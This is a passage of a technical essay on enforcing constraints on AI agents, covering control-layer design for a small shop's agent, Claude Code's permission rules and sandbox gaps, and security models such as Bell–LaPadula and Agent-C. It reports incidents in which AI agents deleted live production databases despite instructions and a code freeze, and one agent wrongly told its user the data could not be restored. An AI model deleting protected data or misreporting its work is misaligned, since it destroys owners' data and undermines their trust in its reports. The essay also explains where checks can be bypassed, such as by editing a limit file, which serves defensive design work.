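The faulty unit sent a false value that ended within a second, then another that was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. In Airbus's simulations of the event, the false value was 50.6° and the true one 2.3°, which average about 26°. The computers commanded 10° of nose-down elevator, 4° from the stall protection and 6° from a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

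The aircraft descended 690 feet before it began to climb back, and the sudden movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and more than 50 people received hospital treatment. Among people whose seat belt use investigators could establish, 31% of those wearing a belt were hurt, compared with 93% of those seated without one. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

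The ATSB considered the software generally very effective. It filtered out almost all of the false values on that flight, and this was the only known dive of its type in more than 28 million flight hours. Looking back, the investigators listed simple additions that would have prevented or reduced the dive, such as limiting how fast each value could change or comparing the values with the aircraft's pitch. Airbus has since redesigned the software so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect the calculation.

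A safeguard on states acts on its process model, and on Flight 72 that model was wrong for about two seconds. Lowering the nose would have been correct if the angle of attack had really been 26°. A flat ban on a command does not have this weakness because it needs no reading of the state.

A safeguard that can issue commands needs better readings than one that can only block actions. Suppose the shop's restore test fails because the test machine's disk is full. If the safeguard treats the failure as proof that no good copy exists and starts a new backup, it will overwrite the oldest of the three copies. If the agent damaged the orders table the day before, three nights of this will replace every good copy with a damaged one. A safeguard that only blocked further deletions would have been a nuisance, but the good copies would still exist.

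### How an agent's readings go wrong

An agent works on the machines that produce its owners' readings, so it can corrupt those readings during ordinary work, without the deliberate tampering an attacker might use to falsify a plant's sensors.

Software often caches recent answers, storing them temporarily to avoid repeating a query, so a monitor may read a list that still includes a backup the agent deleted an hour ago. A margin works for late billing data because spending has a maximum rate, so an hour-old figure still limits what the present total can be. A margin cannot fix an hour-old record that a backup exists, because a single command could have deleted the backup since then. The record is reliable only if no one could have deleted the backup in that hour, which is another reason for C1 to require storage that the agent cannot alter.

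Logs can be misleading even when nothing is trying to deceive. A backup script may write "completed" even though an earlier step failed. The agent may empty a log to free disk space, and a monitor that searches it for errors then finds none. The agent may also stop a noisy alert by editing the script that writes the log, which is reasonable if the alert was false but dangerous otherwise.

An agent's report of its own status is the weakest evidence because it comes from the same process model that the safeguard is supposed to check. If the agent wrongly believes it has copied the database to the new server, it will report that it has. Similarly, the faulty unit on Flight 72 marked its false angles as valid because its built-in tests did not cover that fault.

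### Better readings and their costs

The owners can take readings from several independent sources, which for C2 are the provider's bill, their own ledger, and a cost estimate based on the running machines and the price list. The rule for combining these readings determines how often the safeguard stops the agent unnecessarily and how often it misses a real hazard. Suppose a monitor checks every hour of a 30-day month, and each reading is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, independently of the others.

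| The monitor stops the agent when | False stops per month | Real hazards missed, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Its only reading shows the hazard | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| Any one of three readings shows it | 21 | 1 |
| At least two of three show it | 0.2 | 298 |

Two-out-of-three voting does much better than a single reading on both counts, but it requires building and maintaining three sources. The figures no longer hold if the sources share a fault. Three programs that all query the same cached list amount to one reading. Airbus knew that its computers would reject a correct angle if the other two units gave the same false one, but it judged this extremely improbable. The shop has less reason to assume so, since its sources often run on the same provider.

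The owners can also take readings that the agent cannot alter. A separate machine can use a read-only login to check directly with the storage provider which backups exist, and can send its own log to append-only storage. But the agent then cannot repair the monitor. When the agent legitimately moves the database to another server, the monitor reports the database as missing, and a person has to correct the monitor before work can continue.

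Finally, the owners have to decide what happens when a reading is missing. Many programs treat a missing figure as zero, which is dangerous for spending. It is better to use the margin calculation. If the last bill was $3,800 six hours ago and no new figure arrives, the true total could be rising by $100 an hour. The agent can continue until that figure is 11 hours old, when the total could be $4,900 and the owners have just enough time to stop. That gives them five more hours to restore the feed. The allowed wait should be shorter for a missing backup reading and zero for deletions.

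People need to know the response in advance too. The crew of Flight 72 had two minutes between the start of the fault and the dive. Switching off the faulty unit's air data would have prevented the dive, but the crew received no message to do that and had no procedure for it. Airbus then issued a procedure. That December, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way, and the crew switched off its air data within 28 seconds.

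The response to a bad reading should also specify when to trust readings again. The A330's software correctly ignored a suspicious value, then trusted the next one without a check. The shop's monitor could require two consecutive plausible readings before it lets the agent resume. Readings that suggest damage need a different rule. A drop from 80,000 orders to none could mean a broken sensor or a real deletion, so the monitor should refuse further changes at once and let a person find out which it is.

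All these measures produce false stops, and the harm depends on what the stop does. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains that disabling billing on a project terminates every Google Cloud service in it. The shop would lose its website and nightly backup, so a stop meant to prevent H2 could cause H1. A better stop blocks new machines and purchases but leaves the website and backups running.

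False stops also lead people to switch the safeguard off. A customer who lifts one of Google's spending caps may wait up to an hour for full service, and the cap does not trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. If the shop's owners lift a cap on the 10th because of a false reading and forget to raise the amount, they have no cap until the 1st of the next month.

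## Placing the check where every route passes

The shop's reservation program can refuse only the purchases that go through it. If the agent also holds a cloud credential that can rent machines directly, it can push the shop's spending past $5,000 while the ledger shows $900. The owners therefore have to put each check at a point that every route to the hazard passes through.

### Complete mediation

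Security researchers met this problem when many users' programs began to share one computer and each user's data had to be protected from the others. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data and allows or refuses it. It must run on every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

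Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the first requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and a maintenance agent does much of its work at those times. They are also wary of programs that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. In the shop, the state may have changed too. An engineer might approve "delete old backups" for a whole session when there are three copies, and her approval would still apply when only two are left.

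A reference monitor decides whether a program may write to a file, but C1 depends on whether a complete copy of the order records will still exist afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a protected subsystem, which can check this. It consists of data and the only programs that can use that data directly, so everyone else has to go through those programs. The owner can program any condition into them, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes.

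The reservation program becomes a protected subsystem for spending if it alone holds the credential that can buy things. The agent asks it for a machine, and the program checks the ledger and places the order itself. But nobody can buy anything while the program is down.

### An instruction to the model

An instruction such as "never delete a backup" takes one sentence to write. If the model follows it, it covers every route to deletion, including ones that nobody listed. The model can also use information that no other check has, such as the owner's plan to move the database this afternoon. But nothing enforces the instruction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of the user's instructions at the start of each session, and Anthropic describes its contents as "context, not enforced configuration".

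An instruction also fails when the model is wrong about which system it is working on, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test system and destroyed it. He adds that backups saved only part of the data.

### A rule on one tool

Suppose the server where the shop's agent works holds a file with the administrator password for the backup storage. If the agent can read that file, C1 is already false, because the agent has access to a credential that can be used to alter the storage.

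Claude Code acts through tools, including ones that read files, edit them and run shell commands. The owners can write a rule that denies the reading tool access to the password file. According to Anthropic, the rule also blocks the editing and writing tools on that path, and nothing in a prompt changes what Claude Code allows, because the program applies the rule, not the model. A University of Vermont guide lists the built-in tools for reading, editing, writing and searching files as the ones such rules govern. The list does not include programs that the agent starts from the shell.

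The rule takes one line in a settings file and requires only the file's path. It is enough for an agent that has no shell and can reach the file only through those tools.

### A filter on all tool calls

A single filter that runs before every tool call covers all the agent's tools. In Claude Code, the user can install this filter as a hook, which can block a call regardless of the model's output. The filter can also look up the current state, for instance by counting the backups before allowing a call, but it has to infer what the call will do from the call's text. That is easy for a request to read a named file but often impossible for a shell command that starts a script.

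A missed match does less harm in a list of permitted commands than in a list of forbidden ones. Claude Code lets users list commands that may run outside its sandbox, and it matches them by their text. A script that calls a listed program internally does not match, so it stays inside the sandbox, and at worst it fails to run. If a list of forbidden commands misses a script in the same way, the script runs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing permissions rather than exclusions because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to show up as a refusal, which somebody soon notices.

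The filter covers only the agent the owners installed it on, so it misses a job that the agent scheduled last week, another agent, or an engineer typing at her own terminal. If it refers doubtful calls to a person, 300 calls a day at ten seconds each would take her 50 minutes, and she would probably stop reading them. Course slides from UT Austin call this prompt fatigue. She could, however, think carefully about two requests a week to delete a backup.

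### An operating-system rule on all processes

An operating-system sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can use. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start, so it can block a script's access to the password file without anyone interpreting the command. Anthropic says the limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

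Hooks and the agent's built-in file tools run outside this sandbox. Local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools, also run outside it. The owners therefore have to combine controls to protect the file.

| What might read the password file | Deny rule on the reading tool, sandbox off | Sandbox rule alone | Deny rule, sandbox on | Whole agent in a container that lacks the file |
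|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Programs that a shell command starts | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hooks and local MCP servers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A deny rule with the sandbox on covers the first two rows because Claude Code merges the paths from its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. However, the sandbox is off by default, and when it is on, commands inside it can by default read most of the computer, including any password file that nobody has listed. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has told it to exit instead. The shop's owners should change all three defaults. A running sandbox blocks writes to the settings files that a command could use to give itself more permissions, which provides some of the tamper resistance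 that Anderson required.

Taking the password file off the server would be better still, since no check would then be necessary. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, that every program should have only the privileges its job requires, supports this. If the agent must use a credential, Claude Code's sandbox can give the agent's commands a placeholder and insert the real value only into requests to chosen hosts. The commands then cannot copy the credential, but their requests can still do everything it allows.

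A sandbox has little information about what a network request will do. Claude Code's sandbox allows or refuses connections by host name and, by default, does not decrypt the traffic. The shop's agent needs to reach the cloud provider, and requests to list disks go to the same host as requests to delete them. Sandboxes also break some tools. Anthropic warns that most database drivers cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a host the user has allowed, which is a serious drawback for an agent that maintains a database.

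### A refusal by the resource

Every way of deleting a backup ends at the storage that holds it. If the storage rejects the deletion, it does not matter whether the request came from the agent, a script, an engineer or a thief. The storage also has direct access to its own state.

For example, a constraint in the shop's database can block the deletion of any customer who still has orders, whichever program sends the command. But an account that owns a table can remove its constraints, so the agent needs an account that can change rows but not the table's definition. A person then has to do any upgrade that alters the tables. The database also has no information about backups elsewhere, so it cannot enforce C1.

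For C1, the owners can use storage that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a backup for a fixed period, which has to be longer than it takes to notice damage. Suppose the agent corrupts a few addresses on the 1st, the nightly restore test misses them, and customers' complaints reveal the damage on the 20th. With a 14-day lock, the shop may have only copies made since the 6th, all damaged, whereas with a 35-day lock it still has copies from before the 1st.

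At 40 GB a night and $0.02 per GB a month, 35 copies cost $28 a month. If a customer asks for erasure, their details stay in the locked copies for up to 35 days. A faulty script that writes a backup every minute would store 57,600 GB in a day, and keeping that for 35 days would cost about $1,340, a charge nobody could cancel. The lock that protects C1 could therefore help to break C2, so the owners also need to limit how much anyone can write to the storage.

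A provider's spending cap applies to every agent and script, but Google Cloud's caps don't cover ordinary servers, so they are only an extra barrier for C2.

All these refusals depend on the request's credential. Abdelwahab explains that the token the agent used at PocketOS gave access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest of the four kinds of access that Railway offers. A narrower token would have been limited to one project, or to one environment within a project. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted the live volume. A check on every route therefore protects the data only if the permissions it enforces are narrow enough.

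### Two more databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. The only check on the agent was his instructions not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze anyway, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

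In a post that LatestLY quotes, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which moves the check to the database itself. If the development agent has no credential for the live database, the database rejects all its commands.

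The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. The deletion had not destroyed the copies he needed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reverts database changes, so anyone who had read it would have had better information than the agent.

The second case began with a new laptop. On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file recording which ones it manages. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save a few dollars a month. He describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata:

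1. Terraform's file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates.
2. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it started to do with AWS's command-line tool.
3. He copied the old file across. The agent unpacked it, and it replaced the current one.
4. The agent decided that Terraform's command to destroy everything it manages would be cleaner. The file now listed the live course platform, so the command deleted it, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

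The nightly snapshots disappeared with the database because the agent's credential could delete both in a single request. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get quicker help, he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Most of the earlier enforcement points would probably have failed here. The agent had instructions to delete only duplicates and apparently believed it was doing so. A filter that blocked AWS's command for deleting a database would not have matched a Terraform command that named no database. A sandbox would have had to allow connections to AWS for the task to work.

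AWS itself could have refused to delete the database if deletion protection had been on. This setting makes AWS reject deletion requests, whichever program sends them. Grigorev has since turned it on, but he notes that someone can turn it off from the command line. It therefore protects against an agent only if the agent's credential cannot change the setting. Grigorev also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and he now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

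Each night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup loads, which he had not fully tested before the accident.

### Detecting a violation afterwards

When no check can stand on every route, or the owners decide that one would cost too much, they can fall back on detection. Saltzer and Schroeder call this compromise recording. For example, if an army knows that its enemy has seen a tactical plan, it can make a new one, and the stolen copy becomes worthless. Saltzer and Schroeder add that computer systems rarely use the method, because a clever attacker can undo the damage that would have revealed the intrusion and alter the records. An agent can also erase a log by accident, so the records have to be out of its reach too.

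Detection is enough when the problem can be repaired before it causes a loss. For example, a shop's payment key might end up in a log file that only staff can open. If the shop searches the log every hour and takes 20 minutes to replace the key, the key is exposed to staff for at most 80 minutes. If the key is on a public web page, a thief may use it within that time, so the shop needs a check that stops the key from reaching the page.

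Noticing a loss quickly does not help if the repair depends on something the agent could also destroy. Grigorev noticed the loss within about an hour because the course platform was down, but he could do little himself because his snapshots were gone. He recovered the data only because AWS had a copy he did not know about.

Detection also has to cover failures to act, because a gate can only block actions. If the backup job stops running, the locked storage receives nothing, so a separate machine has to raise an alarm when no recent copy has passed the restore test.

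### Assigning the shop's constraints

The owners keep their instructions and tool rules because these help the agent avoid making requests that a later check would refuse. The checks below enforce the constraints.

| Constraint | Check that refuses | Condition for covering every route | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1:** a complete, tested copy of the order records exists in storage the agent cannot alter | The storage refuses to delete or overwrite a backup for 35 days | Only the backup machine can write to the storage, up to a fixed amount a day, and no credential on it or within the agent's reach can shorten the lock | Nightly restore test, with an alarm if no copy passes |
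| **C2:** charges and commitments for the month never exceed $5,000 | The reservation program refuses any order that would exceed the limit | Only that program holds a credential that can buy anything | Daily comparison of the provider's bill with the ledger |
| **C3, first part:** no payment key exists on any of the shop's machines except the payment server | The payment server refuses to release the keys to any other machine | Staff who handle new keys install them directly on the payment server | Hourly search of the other machines, then replacement of any key found |
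| **C3, second part:** no credential within the agent's reach can read or create a payment key | A program tests each change of permissions before it takes effect | Nobody can change permissions except through that program | Daily comparison of the provider's permission records with C3 |

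## Adding rules that no single state can express

Every check in the shop's table tests whether a constraint will still hold after a change takes effect. An agent can pass by changing whatever the constraint refers to. Computer security researchers argued over this problem in the 1980s, and their example applies to the shop's budget almost unchanged.

### System Z

The example concerned a model that Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s for computers that hold military secrets. Every file has a classification, such as secret or unclassified, and every user has a clearance. A state is secure if it meets three conditions:

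1. No user has read access to a file classified above her clearance.
2. No program, unless the designers trust it, can read files at one level while it writes to files at a lower level.
3. Every access in use appears in a table of permissions.

A system is secure if every state it passes through is secure.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes System Z, which satisfies this definition but protects nothing. Its only rule is that when anyone requests any access to a file, the system lowers every user and file to the lowest level, adds the permission to the table and grants the access. Since all users and files are then at the same level, nobody can read above their clearance or copy data to a lower level. The new state and every later one are therefore secure by the definition, even though everyone can read every file.

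McLean concluded that no definition of security based only on secure states can succeed. Such a definition can at best describe a secure starting point, and something else has to govern the steps from one state to the next.

Two years earlier, McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, had criticized a theorem that many people took as evidence for the model. The theorem states that a system stays secure if it starts secure and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the conditions. McLean reversed one condition so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and then proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The proof works for almost any condition because it uses only induction. If a condition holds at the start and every step preserves it, it always holds. Likewise, a proof that the shop's checks preserve C1 to C3 would not show that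 C1 to C3 describe what the owners want.

### How far the replies succeed

Some defenders answered that the model had always assumed tranquility, the principle that a file's classification does not change while the file is in use. McLean replied that the 1976 report on the model does not include this principle, and that one of the report's rules, written for the Multics operating system, violates it. He added that a system that never allowed such a change would be too restrictive to be practical. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in different mathematics. He could not find the word "tranquility" in the 1976 report, although some of the report's results state the condition without naming it.

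Others pointed out that System Z does not follow the rules for Multics. McLean compared those rules to the solution (3, 4) of x² + y² = 25, the equation for points five units from the origin. The Multics rules are only one example of a system that fits the definition, just as (3, 4) is only one point on the circle, and x + y = 7 does not hold for every point on it.

In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988), Bell defended the model as an abstraction that covered three aspects of security and was never presented as covering all of them. A designer who wants to exclude System Z can add tranquility, which Bell traced to the first report on the model, from 1973. He distinguished strong tranquility, under which levels never change, from weak tranquility, under which they change only when someone with the authority explicitly requests it.

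Bell also argued that System Z's rule is sometimes what a customer wants. Soldiers who work near the enemy may carry a computer that has to destroy its secrets before capture. It overwrites every file and then marks the empty files unclassified. The model does not represent the overwriting, so it includes only the mass downgrade, which looks just like System Z. Bell's last objection was that a single example cannot prove a claim about every definition based on states.

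Bell is right about that. System Z works because the model compares accesses with classifications that are part of the state, so the system can meet the condition by changing the classifications. A condition with a fixed limit, such as a maximum temperature for a reactor core, has no equivalent of System Z. But Bell's other replies concede McLean's practical point. Tranquility restricts how the state may change, so a list of acceptable states cannot express it. In the soldiers' case, the harmless downgrade and the disastrous one end with the same levels and differ only in whether the computer erased the files beforehand.

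### Raising the limit before spending

C2 sets the limit at $5,000, but the reservation program has to read that number from somewhere, such as a settings file. In practice, it checks whether spending is at most the number in the file. The program might refuse an order that the agent needs to finish a job, and the agent might then find the file.

| Step | Limit | Spending | Spending at most the limit? |
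|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | $5,000 | $0 | Yes |
| The agent edits the file | $10,000 | $0 | Yes |
| The agent places its orders | $10,000 | $9,000 | Yes |

Every state passes, and the shop has spent $4,000 more than its owners allowed.

The remedy is a transition constraint, a condition on two successive states and the request that led from one to the other. If L is the limit before a change and L′ the limit after it, the owners require that

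L′ = L, unless the person with authority over C2 requested the change.

The transition constraint protects the budget only if the limit is $5,000 when the owners install the check and the reservation program keeps spending at or below the limit. Spending then never exceeds the last figure that an authorised person approved. If the agent had raised the limit to $10,000 before the owners installed the check, the constraint would preserve the wrong figure. McLean likewise ended with a definition that combines a secure initial state with secure steps.

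McLean's rules for steps forbid an action that grants access from changing any levels, which rules out System Z's single rule. But a user could still lower a file's classification while nobody has it open and then read it in a separate step. McLean acknowledged that such changes can lead to breaches and that his rules had no security officer to control them. The constraint therefore has to name a person, and the shop's check has to verify who sent the request, using a credential that the agent cannot reach.

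The other constraints also depend on things an agent could change. C1 compares each backup with a ledger of order numbers, so an agent that could delete numbers from the ledger could make an incomplete backup pass. The owners already prevented this by making the ledger append-only, which is a transition constraint. C3 allows payment keys only on the payment server, so an agent that could relabel the web server as the payment server could put the keys there without violating C3. The owners need a rule that only a named person may change that label.

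A program has to check a transition constraint at every change, because comparing occasional snapshots can miss a violation. An agent could give its credential read access to the payment keys at 10:05, read the keys at 10:06 and remove the access at 10:07. Snapshots of the permissions at 10:00 and 11:00 would be identical.

A rule about single steps can also allow too much in total. If the owners let the agent raise the limit by up to $500 at a time, ten raises can take it from $5,000 to $10,000. To prevent this, the check has to use a record of the earlier raises.

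### Rules that depend on the past

Requirements can depend on more than one state in several ways, and each way calls for a different repair.

| What the shop requires | What a check has to consider |
|---|---|
| Only an authorised person raises the spending limit | Two successive states and the request between them |
| The agent sends no outside email after reading customer data | Everything the agent has done so far |
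| Every refund eventually gets a confirmation | What the agent will do later |
| Nothing an outsider receives depends on the payment keys | What would have happened with different keys |

Take the rule about email. Reading leaves the database unchanged, so the shop's data look the same whether the agent read the customer table before sending a message or never read it. The owners can repair this with a history variable, a variable added to the state to record something that happened earlier. In this case it is a flag:

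1. The flag is "no" when the agent's session begins.
2. The database sets it to "yes" when it returns customer data to the agent.
3. The mail server refuses outside messages from the agent while the flag is "yes".

The database has to set the flag, because an agent responsible for setting it could forget or choose not to. Any other way of reading the data must set the flag too. Otherwise, the agent could read the customers' details in a backup file, the flag would stay at "no", and the mail server would send the message.

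Deciding when to reset the flag is harder. If it never resets, an agent that looks up one customer can never send outside email again. Resetting it for each new session works only if no customer data carries over, but an agent may save the customer's address in a notes file and open it the next day.

Some rules require the check to store more than a flag. Suppose a customer service agent must identify a customer before it reads her order. A flag that records only that someone has identified herself would let that customer see another person's order, so the check has to store her identity and compare it with that of the order's owner. A rule about totals requires a running sum, such as all refunds to one customer today.

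### Turning safety properties into state constraints

The rules that history variables can capture are called safety properties. In the standard definition, by the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, a requirement is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterward can repair it. A rule against sending email after reading customer data is one example, because the agent can't undo the violation once it has sent the message. The sequence of actions up to and including the violation is called a bad prefix.

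With enough history stored, every safety property becomes a state constraint. The construction has three steps:

1. Add a variable *h* to the state that records every action so far.
2. Let *B* be the set of all histories that contain a bad prefix.
3. Require that *h* is never in *B*.

A run violates the property exactly when it has a bad prefix. The state constraint fails in the same runs, because *h* enters *B* as soon as a bad prefix occurs and never enters it otherwise.

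A complete log keeps growing, but a check rarely needs all of it. Two histories can be recorded as the same value if the rule permits the same sequences of actions after each. For the email rule, every possible history falls into one of three groups: the agent has not read customer data, has read it but sent nothing since, or has already broken the rule.

The construction also covers transition constraints. If the shop's state includes a record of who last changed the limit, then "an authorised person made the last change" is a condition on a single state. McLean's conclusion thus holds for states without memory, such as those in the Bell–LaPadula model. Adding memory makes a rule expressible, but something still has to detect each relevant action, as with the variable for false messages.

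### Duties and the limits of a gate

"Every refund eventually gets a confirmation" is a liveness property, not a safety property. A run in which the agent has paid a refund but not yet confirmed it could still satisfy the rule later, so no finite history is a bad prefix.

Owners can turn a duty into a safety property by setting a deadline. If a refund confirmation has to go out within 24 hours, the check needs one history variable, the age of the oldest unconfirmed refund. A run breaks the rule when that age passes 24 hours. A gate cannot make the agent write the message, just as it cannot make the agent renew an expiring backup, so the owners can have a separate program send a standard confirmation at hour 23.

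Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves what a gate can enforce when it decides on each action before the action takes effect and nobody can undo the action afterwards. A sound gate never lets a bad prefix through, and a transparent gate never blocks or alters any action of an agent whose whole run obeys the policy. For any policy that at least one run can satisfy, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise a bad prefix.

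Building the gate is the easy half of the proof, since it only has to track the history and refuse any action that would complete a bad prefix. Ray's example for the other half is the rule that every payment must have a later confirmation. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and nobody can take the payment back, so the gate fails to enforce the policy. The same argument works for any policy that is not a safety property, because some run violates the policy even though it could still have turned out well at every step, and a transparent gate has to allow each step. Letting the gate choose at random or replace actions with others does not help.

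A program that can delay actions can hold the payment until the agent has written the confirmation, then release both. The shop could handle refunds this way, unless the confirmation has to include a reference number that the payment company issues only after paying. In that case, the deadline is the best remaining option.

Ray also studies which sets of rules a program can analyse in advance, for instance to find out whether a rule can ever refuse anything. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test whether a counter is zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the analysis would have to solve the halting problem.

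Caps, quotas and rate limits are easier to analyse if their counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. Suppose the shop lets the agent refund each customer at most $100 a day, in whole dollars. Every total above $100 has the same effect, so the analysis needs only 102 values, 0 to 100 and a single value, 101, for anything higher. Each customer's total is independent of the others, so analysing one customer covers them all. Each day has its own counter, so counters never need resetting. A trusted clock has to supply the date, or the agent could label today's refund as tomorrow's.

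These results do not cover rules that compare two counters. If the limit can change, "spending is at most the limit" is such a rule, so the version of C2 that the agent could defeat by editing a file is also harder to analyse. With a fixed limit of $5,000, C2 needs one counter per month. The results do not cover the reservation ledger either, because it falls when a job costs less than the agent reserved, but a ledger that stays between $0 and $5,000 has few enough values for a program to search them all. Every version is simple to enforce, because the gate only adds one amount and compares the result with the limit.

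The theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to questions about each action. That is reasonable for "is the total above $100?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?", where the gate must rely on a judge that can be wrong. Ray tested two small language models as judges by running an agent through 949 simulated tasks that included attacks. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With the stricter judge, only 4 succeeded, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed. Stronger models would probably judge better, but the theorem would still not cover their mistakes.

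### Agent-C

Several research groups have built gates that record what an agent has done. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Agent-C, which lets a developer write rules about the order of tool calls. "Before" requires that an earlier call happened, "After" requires that a later one will, and "Seq" requires that two calls occur in a given order. A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current contents of a database.

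One Agent-C rule lets a shop's order-handling agent look up an order only after it has successfully identified the user by email, and only if the order belongs to that user. The history of the agent's calls is not always enough to check a rule. A refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, and the earlier calls may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's records.

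When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log of earlier calls and translates the log and the rules into a logical formula. A solver program then tests whether any continuation of the log could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model produce another.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The table gives results for two leading models of 2025. A run counts as completed only if it also followed the rules.

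| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

As with SOTERIA, the 100% figures follow from the design, so the completion figures are better evidence. They show that blocking forbidden calls did not leave the agents stuck, although some of the gain may come from runs that used to reach the goal by breaking a rule. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of those runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

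Agent-C can refuse a call that would make a duty impossible to fulfil, but it cannot force the agent to fulfil one, which agrees with Ray's theorem. If the agent stops while a duty is outstanding, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, and the proof that finished runs comply excludes these runs.

The assumption that no other process changes the data the tools use would be a problem for the shop, because customers place and cancel orders while the agent works. An order could change between the solver's check and the call, so the owners would have to make the check and the tool's change to the data a single step, as the reservation program does for money.

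### Secrecy

Suppose an agent reads a payment key that ends in 7 and then emails a supplier to order seven boxes of packing tape. The shop may have needed seven boxes. Even a complete log of the agent's actions can't settle whether the email reveals part of the key, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the key had ended in 4. If it would have ordered four boxes, the email reveals the last digit.

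Secrecy is therefore a condition on how several possible runs compare with each other. Rushby describes an early definition of this type, from researchers at SRI International, in which nothing that highly cleared users do may affect what less cleared users later receive. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later coined the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on the whole set of runs a system could produce. A history variable records only the run that took place, so it cannot capture hyperproperties in general.

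No gate can rerun the agent with every possible key, so designers approximate secrecy with information-flow labels. Each piece of data carries a label such as "private", anything derived from it gets a label at least as strict, and a gate blocks private data from reaching a tool that sends it outside. The label is a history variable attached to the data instead of the session, so the notes file is still private when the agent opens it the next day. Bell and LaPadula's classifications work similarly but belong to files, and the two said they expected their model to protect the containers of information instead of the information itself.

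Doshi and colleagues propose labels for their calendar agent. In their example, a user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent's email asking a colleague to move the meeting reveals what the appointment is for. Their scheme keeps an event's details private to its attendees, so a gate would stop the email. They want every tool labeled with what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool can also label data as "unsure", and the gate then prompts the user.

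A label records only that private data could have influenced a text, so a gate that relies on labels also refuses harmless messages. This is a serious problem for a language model, because everything in its context can affect every word it writes. Labels that account for this mark everything the agent writes after reading one private event as private. Doshi and colleagues list workarounds from earlier work, such as replacing private values with placeholders that the model can pass between tools without reading the values.

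They also mention a cruder option that needs no labels, forbidding the agent from sending email once it has listed the calendar's events. This would conflict with their other rule, that the agent must email every attendee after changing an event. An agent that has to list events to find a clash could never resolve it without breaking one of the rules. A solver like Agent-C's would detect the conflict when the agent first tried to change an event, since no continuation could satisfy both rules.

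Doshi and colleagues tested only a logical model of the tools, so they have less evidence than Kamath and colleagues. Their scheme also depends on each tool's supplier labeling it correctly. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies could limit agents to trusted suppliers or require certification, but a supplier could still misjudge which data are private and label the tool wrongly.

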